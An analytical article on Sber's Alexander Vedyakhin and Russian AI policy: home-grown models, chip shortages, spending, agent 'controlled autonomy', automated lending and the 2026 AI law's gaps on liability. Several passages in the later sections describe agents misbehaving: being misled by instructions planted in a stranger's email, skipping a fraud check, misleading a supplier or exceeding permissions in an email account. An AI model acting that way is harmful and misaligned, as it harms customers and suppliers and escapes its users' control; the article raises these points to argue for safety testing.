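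Vedyakhin's claim that Alliance members built their models independently of external suppliers is too strong. GigaChat uses designs that DeepSeek published, and Xinhua's *Russia's Sberbank learns from China's AI dev. experience* (2024) quotes him as saying in December 2024 that Sberbank was "inspired in many ways" by China's models. The Alliance's article on the July interview also cites T-Bank's open models, T-Lite and T-Pro, as evidence of a mature Russian industry. T-Bank says it built the first versions on Qwen, so they are retrained foreign models of the kind that Vedyakhin had told Reuters were not enough. Without them, the models that count toward his minimum of two or three original ones are mainly GigaChat and Yandex's.

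### What membership of the club is worth

Vedyakhin has described Russia as one of seven countries with home-grown AI. He also acknowledged to Bryanski that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power and that the gap would probably grow, which he blamed mainly on Western sanctions. The two statements are compatible only if every country with its own model counts towards the seven, however weak the model.

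The nuclear comparison is misleading. A small nuclear arsenal deters a much larger power because even a few warheads can destroy cities. A second-rate language model gives its owner no comparable leverage, and its users can switch to a better one. Nuclear states also guard their weapon designs, whereas several AI developers publish their models' weights.

In 2024 Vedyakhin hoped that talented scientists and engineers would make up for a lack of computers. He said Russia would not compete in building giant data centres but would concentrate on clever models similar to Meta's Llama. Gref was more pessimistic at Sber's GigaConf in September 2026. He estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and feared that the lag would persist. The radio station Govorit Moskva reported him as saying that the winners now are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which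 takes a great deal of computing power. According to Kommersant, he believes Chinese companies do not face the same limit.

Gref's estimate of a six-month lag behind China is no worse than Vedyakhin's 2024 estimate, although Vedyakhin was also comparing Russia with the United States. The growing shortage of computers has not obviously put Russia further behind China. One likely reason is that Chinese developers publish so much of their work, which lets Sber keep the gap roughly constant. If so, Chinese restrictions would hurt Russian developers as well as Russian users.

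Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, replied to Gref at the same conference that how people use a model is becoming much more important than its size. Putin made a similar point in November. He had once said that whoever held a monopoly in AI would be "ruler of the world", but now said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, RBC reported.

Vedyakhin's position has also changed. In an interview with the Chinese site ifeng Finance (2026), published the day after Putin's speech, he said that technological sovereignty requires computing power, data, trained people and suitable regulation as well as a language model, and that a country with a model but too few computers will still be limited. For the BRICS countries, he said, the speed of putting AI to work matters more than who develops a model first. By Sber's estimate, generative AI could add about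 1.2 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity. Russia's productivity grew by only about 1% a year between 2014 and 2024.

This is a more realistic position than the "nuclear club", but it weakens the case for national models. If speed of adoption matters most, a company should use the best model it can get today, even if that is a Chinese model run on its own servers.

### Whether the spending pays

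Vedyakhin told Bryanski that AI's energy consumption made returns on investment "either very distant or not visible at all". He argued that technology was changing so quickly that excessive spending on infrastructure might never pay off, and that Russia was safe from an "AI bubble" because it had not overspent. The reasoning is plausible, since a data centre takes years to earn back its cost and its chips may be outdated by then, but it also suits Sber, which cannot buy as many chips as it wants.

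Gref said in November 2026 that the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis, according to a Vedomosti headline, which fits Vedyakhin's warning about hype. But Gref's explanation for the lag behind China implies that Russia has too little infrastructure. Putin seems to agree, as he proposed public-private partnerships that month to build data centres faster.

Sber itself is spending much more. Its chief financial officer, Taras Skvortsov, said it put about 100 billion roubles ($1.15 billion) into AI research and development in 2024 and planned to invest 350 billion (about $4 billion at the same exchange rate) "by 2026" (Chugueva and Zhang, 2026, *Customer-oriented approach vital in AI-driven economy, says Sberbank CFO*). The second figure could be one year's budget or a total for several years, so it doesn't show that annual spending has more than tripled.

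Vedyakhin expected Sber to earn about 500 billion roubles from AI in 2026, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). Gref put the total for three years at about 1.5 trillion, according to Sukhorukov's report from the bank's investor day, *1,5 трлн рублей от ИИ, инвестиции в продление жизни, продажа активов* (2026). These sums do not contradict Vedyakhin's doubts about infrastructure, because Sber decides for itself what counts as a gain from AI, and a bank can save a lot of money with ordinary statistical models that judge borrowers better and need no giant data centre. The totals do not show how much of the money GigaChat brings in.

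### Chinese chips and Russian ones

In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but there is little sign so far that this has solved the shortage. In September he still named a lack of computing power as the main reason for the lag, and the hardware requirements for GigaChat 4, released in November, are for Nvidia processors. Sber may be using some Chinese chips in its own data centres, but outsiders who download the model would still start with Nvidia's.

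Moving a large model from one make of chip to another is slow because engineers have to rewrite and retune the software that performs the model's calculations. Training is usually harder to move than everyday use because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without errors. Success would reduce the effect of American sanctions, but it would also leave Sber dependent on Chinese manufacturers and on the Chinese government, which may one day restrict exports of chips as well as models. In his ifeng Finance interview, Vedyakhin called reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure a major risk.

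Sber is therefore buying into Russian chipmaking. In January 2026 it finished buying 41.9% of the microelectronics company Element for 27 billion roubles, and by the end of the summer it owned 49.8%, according to Kommersant. In September the technology site iXBT (2026) reported that Sber was preparing to buy NM-Tech, which is taking part in a project to make 28-nanometre chips. The leading manufacturers introduced that generation in about 2011, and Nvidia's H100 is several generations ahead of it. Such factories can make useful electronics, but they will not produce replacements for the processors that train GigaChat any time soon.

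The bank's more adventurous project is a processor that calculates with light and could use less energy than an electronic one. Sber showed a prototype at AI Journey on 28 November 2026. It performs more than a trillion operations a second. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly a thousand times as many in typical AI work. Senior vice-president Andrey Belevtsev presented the processor as a way to make running models cheaper, and did not suggest that it could train them.

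Gref has promised that Sber will show in 2027 how to develop "the whole technology stack", according to Prime's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026). Vedyakhin plans to promote the same approach to the BRICS countries and their partners that year. He presents it as cooperation in which each country decides which parts of the stack to own and which to get from others. Russia can already make its own models but will have to keep importing advanced chips.

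## Vedyakhin on AI agents, human control and regulation, 2025–2026

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and act through other software. Under Vedyakhin's rule of "controlled autonomy", an agent may act alone only as far as the consequences of an error allow. He explained the idea to the Chinese outlet GeekPark during the WAIC conference in July 2026, and AI Alliance Russia summarised the interview.

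### How controlled autonomy works

Vedyakhin uses ticket booking as his example of a low-risk task for AI agents. If an agent books the wrong train, the user loses the price of a ticket and some time. An agent that issues a loan commits the bank's money, so an error costs many times more. He thinks agents should not decide alone in health care or complex production chains because the consequences of an error are too serious. He would allow them in critical infrastructure only once they have built up "reliability statistics on routine tasks".

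Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this rule could be. Suppose a wrong booking wastes 20,000 roubles and an agent gets one booking in a hundred wrong, for an average loss of 200 roubles per booking. If a wrong loan decision loses 20 million roubles, the agent could make only one mistake in 100,000 decisions for the average loss to stay the same. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 decisions without an error, by the common statistical rule of thumb that *n* error-free tasks rule out an error rate above 3/*n*. A bank earns interest on loans and can accept a higher average loss, but the required record still grows with the cost of a mistake.

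A good record on routine tasks may also be little evidence of how an agent will handle harder ones. An agent that books trains reliably may still fail to spot a company with falsified accounts. The record also covers only the version of the software that was used, and Sber releases a new version of GigaChat every few months, which can fail in ways the old one did not.

Sber's own products apply the principle to different degrees. GigaNetwork, which it showed at WAIC, is a platform where agents from different companies negotiate. GigaAgent is a personal assistant that reads the user's email, calendar and task list. According to CNews, the November 2026 version can work in the background without step-by-step supervision, but it stays within the powers the user has delegated and asks permission for important actions. This design is sensible if the agent correctly recognises important actions.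 However, an email from a stranger could contain instructions meant to mislead it, so Sber would do better to use ordinary software to specify which actions need permission than to let the model decide.

### Lending as the test case

Vedyakhin said at WAIC that Sber issues all its loans to individuals automatically, according to *Сегодня создать ИИ-агента может практически любой* (2026), an article on the Nizhny Novgorod news site V gorode N. Consumer lending suits automation because the loans are small, similar and numerous, and the bank eventually finds out which borrowers repaid. Corporate loans are larger, fewer and less alike.

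At the end of 2025 Sber issued its first corporate loan in which no employee took part between application and decision. The Alliance's account omits the borrower and the amount, so the loan's risk is hard to judge. A small loan to a company with a long history at the bank could be less risky than an ordinary mortgage. The case shows that Sber's software can complete the whole procedure, but one loan is not enough to show that it is reliable, and a corporate loan can take years to go bad.

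Vedyakhin's principle also leaves open whose losses count. A bank that wrongly approves a loan loses money and notices. If it wrongly refuses one, it loses a little interest and probably never finds out, but the applicant may lose a home or a business. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore give a machine too much freedom to refuse people. Small errors can also add up, because a faulty model makes the same mistake with every similar customer.

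### What Sber's figures measure

Vedyakhin has given many figures for AI at Sber, and some of them changed meaning between reports.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of mortgage deals | July 2026 | Deals that AI helps to approve |
| 5 trillion roubles | July 2026 | Total loans of borrowers whom AI helped to assess, or corporate loans issued with AI's help |
| "A few per cent" | July 2026 | Processes in which an agent acts without human control, or companies that use autonomous agents with a real economic effect |
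| More than 1,000 | September 2026 | AI agents in use at Sber |
| Up to 81.5% | September 2026 | Working time that employees save |
| About 8 trillion roubles | November 2026 | Loans to large and the largest businesses issued with AI |

V gorode N published both versions of the 5 trillion figure and of the "few per cent" in articles on the same day. The second definition of each is more reliable because it comes from a direct quotation of Vedyakhin's interview with the Chinese portal iFeng. On that reading, the "few per cent" describes companies in general, not Sber's own autonomy.

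The mortgage figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that Sber issues all loans to individuals automatically, since mortgages are loans to individuals. He may have left mortgages out of that claim, or counted ordinary rule-based software as automatic. Such software can approve or reject an applicant with a formula based on income and debts, without using an AI agent.

PrimaMedia's *Ведяхин сообщил о развитии кредитования бизнеса с помощью ИИ* (2026) puts business lending with AI at 8 trillion roubles (nearly $100 billion), compared with 5 trillion four months earlier. The two totals may cover different groups of clients, so they may not show how fast this lending grew. Lending "with AI" can mean anything from one automated check in an analyst's file to a decision made entirely by a machine.

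None of these sums shows whether AI lends well. To show that, Sber would have to follow loans for several years and publish default rates for those approved by machines and those approved by employees for similar borrowers. If the borrowers differed, machine-approved loans could default less often just because the bank gave machines the easy cases. Refusals are harder to check, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A bank can get some idea by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would turn down, but this costs money.

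The September figures, which V gorode N reported from the Eastern Economic Forum, are weaker. One is that employees save "up to" 81.5% of their working time, which would cut a 40-hour week to about seven and a half hours. The words "up to" suggest that this is the best result for some task or team, and V gorode N gives no average or method. It also reports a 70% increase in the speed of preparing reports, which cuts the time needed by only about 41%. It describes more than 1,000 agents completing "hundreds" of tasks a day together with staff, which, taken literally, is an average of less than one task per agent per day.

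Vedyakhin's estimates for the whole economy are even less precise. He told Kommersant on 1 December 2026 that, by Sber analysts' calculations, agents could save between 12 trillion and a little over 40 trillion roubles in payroll. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, which makes it a poor basis for planning. The national strategy's target for the economic effect of all AI is 11.2 trillion roubles, but the two figures probably measure different things, since Vedyakhin expects many of the workers to move to other tasks rather than lose their jobs.

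### Is responsibility the real barrier?

Vedyakhin said in July that technology no longer held agents back and that "the barrier is fear of responsibility". He argued that almost anyone can now create an agent by describing a task in ordinary language, but that businesses are afraid to let agents make decisions, and that the law and companies' own risk management have not kept up with the technology.

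Lending gives this argument some support. The bank that runs the software also bears the loss on a bad loan, so it does not have to agree with anyone else on who pays. In a hospital, the patient suffers from the mistake, and the doctor, hospital and developer can blame one another. Unsurprisingly, banks have automated more decisions than hospitals. Vedyakhin said that health care accounts for about a quarter of AI systems in Russia's regions, but that these systems mostly advise doctors, who must understand the reasoning behind a diagnosis and cannot trust an algorithm blindly.

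Businesses fear responsibility for AI agents partly because agents make mistakes. If agents almost never failed, a supplier could promise to pay for the rare accident, or an insurer could cover it cheaply. By demanding reliability statistics, Vedyakhin concedes that agents are still unproven for critical work. GigaChat 4's weak result on longer software projects also suggests that Sber has technical problems left to solve.

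He said the challenge of the next few years is to move from AI that helps with a decision to AI that "makes the decision and answers for the result", specifically where errors are expensive. This conflicts with the Alliance's 2021 ethics code, under which a person or legal entity must always answer for what an AI system does. He was speaking at a conference and may have put it loosely. But only the code's version is workable, because a machine can't pay compensation or lose a licence.

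### Russia's AI law

Parliament passed Russia's first dedicated AI law while Vedyakhin was making this argument. The digital ministry had published a much broader draft on 18 March 2026 and invited comments until 15 April, according to the law firm KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). A presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code. In June, while the draft was being rewritten, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the drafters had left responsibility for AI's results to later regulations. The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the final text no longer contains the liability provisions.

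The State Duma passed the shortened bill on 8 July. The government published the signed law on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), and its main provisions took effect on 1 September. The law applies to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, give GigaChat as an example. The law does not cover traditional machine learning, as Denuo points out. Many credit-scoring models use traditional machine learning, so the law does not cover some of the software that most affects Sber's customers.

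Most of the duties start on 1 March 2027, and they fall on developers whose models have "sovereign" or "national" status. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these developers will have to secure their models, write operating rules and keep enough technical documentation for someone to assess whether the model is safe to use. The law is still generous to a company in Sber's position, because in return these developers can receive state support and train on lawfully accessible copyrighted works. The government may also decide that only models with this status are allowed for certain purposes, although existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to comply.

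After the Duma's vote, Vedyakhin complained that rules were missing, and he was right about the rules on liability. He wanted the authorities to develop regulation, control systems and ways of explaining an AI's decisions alongside the technology, but did not ask them to slow it down.

### Who would pay for an agent's mistake

Without a special rule, Russia's ordinary civil law applies. Under the Civil Code, whoever causes harm must generally pay for it unless they can show that they were not at fault. Software is not a legal person, so a court has to identify the person or company responsible for it.

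An example from Vedyakhin's December interview shows why this is difficult. The owner of a beauty salon teaches an agent to call clients and collect their opinions, then offers it to other salons as a ready-made administrator. If a second salon let the agent order supplies and it bought 1,000 bottles of shampoo instead of ten, the supplier would have an order in that salon's name and would want it to pay. The salon might blame the owner who trained the agent, and that owner might blame the company whose language model misread the stock list. The outcome would depend on their contracts, what authority the second salon had given the agent, and whether the supplier should have noticed that the order was absurd. A court would also need records of what the agent did, which a small salon probably doesn't keep.

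The Ministry of Economic Development proposed rules for such cases in November 2026, in a draft national strategy for digital platforms. The government would have to decide how to identify an agent, the company operating it and the person it acts for, and then how to divide liability for damage among those involved, Kommersant reported. It would first test the rules in an experimental legal regime, a temporary arrangement for trying out rules before they become law. Identification is the right place to start, because people cannot recover money from a company they cannot find. But the proposal leaves most of the work to the government, which still has to decide who pays, Vedomosti noted.

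Earlier that month, the ministry's first deputy head, Maxim Kolesnikov, had argued that the risks of agents require regulation that does not hold the technology back, BFM.ru reported in *Минэкономразвития включило агентную экономику в проект стратегии до 2036 года* (2026). This is close to Vedyakhin's position.

In the headline of a Vedomosti interview on 26 November, Vedyakhin forecast that agents may soon become familiar participants in deals, especially between companies. This is plausible. He told GeekPark that AI already negotiates with suppliers and completes some of Sber's purchases. Two companies that trade regularly can also agree in advance who pays for an agent's errors, which a shopper on a marketplace can't easily do. An agent can take part in a deal this way without legally becoming a party to it.

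### The Alliance's part in writing the rules

On the day of that interview, Putin asked digital platforms, banks, the AI Alliance and business associations to work out rules together for how people and AI systems interact and to send proposals to the government, according to Life.ru's *Путин призвал определить, что ИИ не может делать без участия человека* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин поручил защитить россиян от угроз ИИ* (2026) reported that he also warned against excessive bans. Until then the Alliance had been best known for voluntary codes, including one for AI in medicine and health care that it adopted with the medical community. The new proposals could become binding law, whereas a voluntary code can guide a doctor's use of AI but cannot settle whether the hospital or the developer compensates an injured patient.

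Vedyakhin has a serious conflict of interest because he chairs the supervisory board of a body that will help write rules for agents and is a senior executive of a company that sells them. Sber is a bank, runs digital platforms and belongs to the Alliance, so it fits at least three of the four groups Putin named. Yandex is already helping to draft the ministry's platform strategy. Vedomosti expects Yandex and Sber to gain most from rules that let agents make purchases, because they own both AI models and marketplaces. Life.ru's list includes no consumer organisation.

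Independent online sellers fear that when an agent chooses the goods, only big brands will reach buyers, and they will have to pay a lot to do so, according to BFM.ru. A company that runs the agent and also owns a marketplace could earn more by recommending its own listings. Good rules would make such a company disclose payments for placement and let shoppers use other agents. Both requirements would cost Sber and Yandex money.

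A reasonable reply to the objection is that officials need advice from people who know how agents fail, and most of those people work for companies that build them. The Alliance's members also compete with one another, so Yandex has no reason to accept a rule that favours only Sber. The government makes the final decision, and outside lawyers can change a draft, as the presidential council did with its objections to the AI bill.

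The replies justify consulting the Alliance but not leaving consumers out. Competitors can still agree on rules that shift the cost of errors to users, because all of them would benefit. The Alliance is also fairly close to the officials who will judge its advice, since its director, Valeria Vorobyova, came from the same economy ministry. Vedyakhin could reduce the conflict by stepping back from the Alliance's work on liability, or by publishing its proposals alongside sellers' and consumers' objections.

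### Goals and AGI

Vedyakhin told GeekPark that because current models cannot set their own goals, the task is to build "practical, hands-on" AI rather than race for AGI, meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Russia's new law reflects a similar assumption, since its definition of a large model refers to objectives that a person has set.

He is right in the sense that a language model does nothing until someone starts it, and a person or company chooses its general purpose. But an agent has to choose intermediate goals to be useful. GigaAgent divides a request into stages, decides what information it needs and writes code if necessary. Since November it has also looked for situations where it could help, without waiting for a request. The user still sets the overall aim, but the agent increasingly decides how and when to pursue it.

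Those intermediate choices can cause harm even if nobody gave the agent a bad goal. An agent told to approve loans faster could skip a slow fraud check, and one told to cut purchasing costs could mislead a supplier. Neither needs general intelligence or ambitions of its own to do this, so agents warrant caution even if they have no independent goals. Controlled autonomy makes more sense as a response to these ordinary failures.

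The Alliance also described GigaAgent as a "self-developing" agent whose evolution visitors to WAIC could watch in real time. It did not explain what was developing. The agent may only have been saving notes and useful procedures, which is a much smaller change than modifying its own model. Even so, an agent's past record is a less reliable guide if the agent keeps changing, and Sber would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each important change.

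Avoiding a race for AGI also suits a company that is short of computing power. Vedyakhin's economic forecasts are less modest. In the Kommersant interview, he guessed that about 80% of office work is routine and said that AI is very good at removing routine, either by helping people with it or by taking it over entirely. Software that could do this across most office jobs would be a long way towards AGI, even if Sber didn't call it that.

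The test scores Sber released with GigaChat 4 do not show whether its agents are safe. A model can do well on SWE-bench, for example, and still exceed its permissions in someone's email account. A useful safety test would give the agent real tools and an incentive to break a rule, then count how often it broke the rule and how often it asked for permission when it should have. If Sber seeks sovereign or national status for GigaChat, the documentation that the AI law requires from March 2027 could include such results. Denuo and Pepeliaev Group describe a duty to keep these documents, but neither mentions a duty to publish them.
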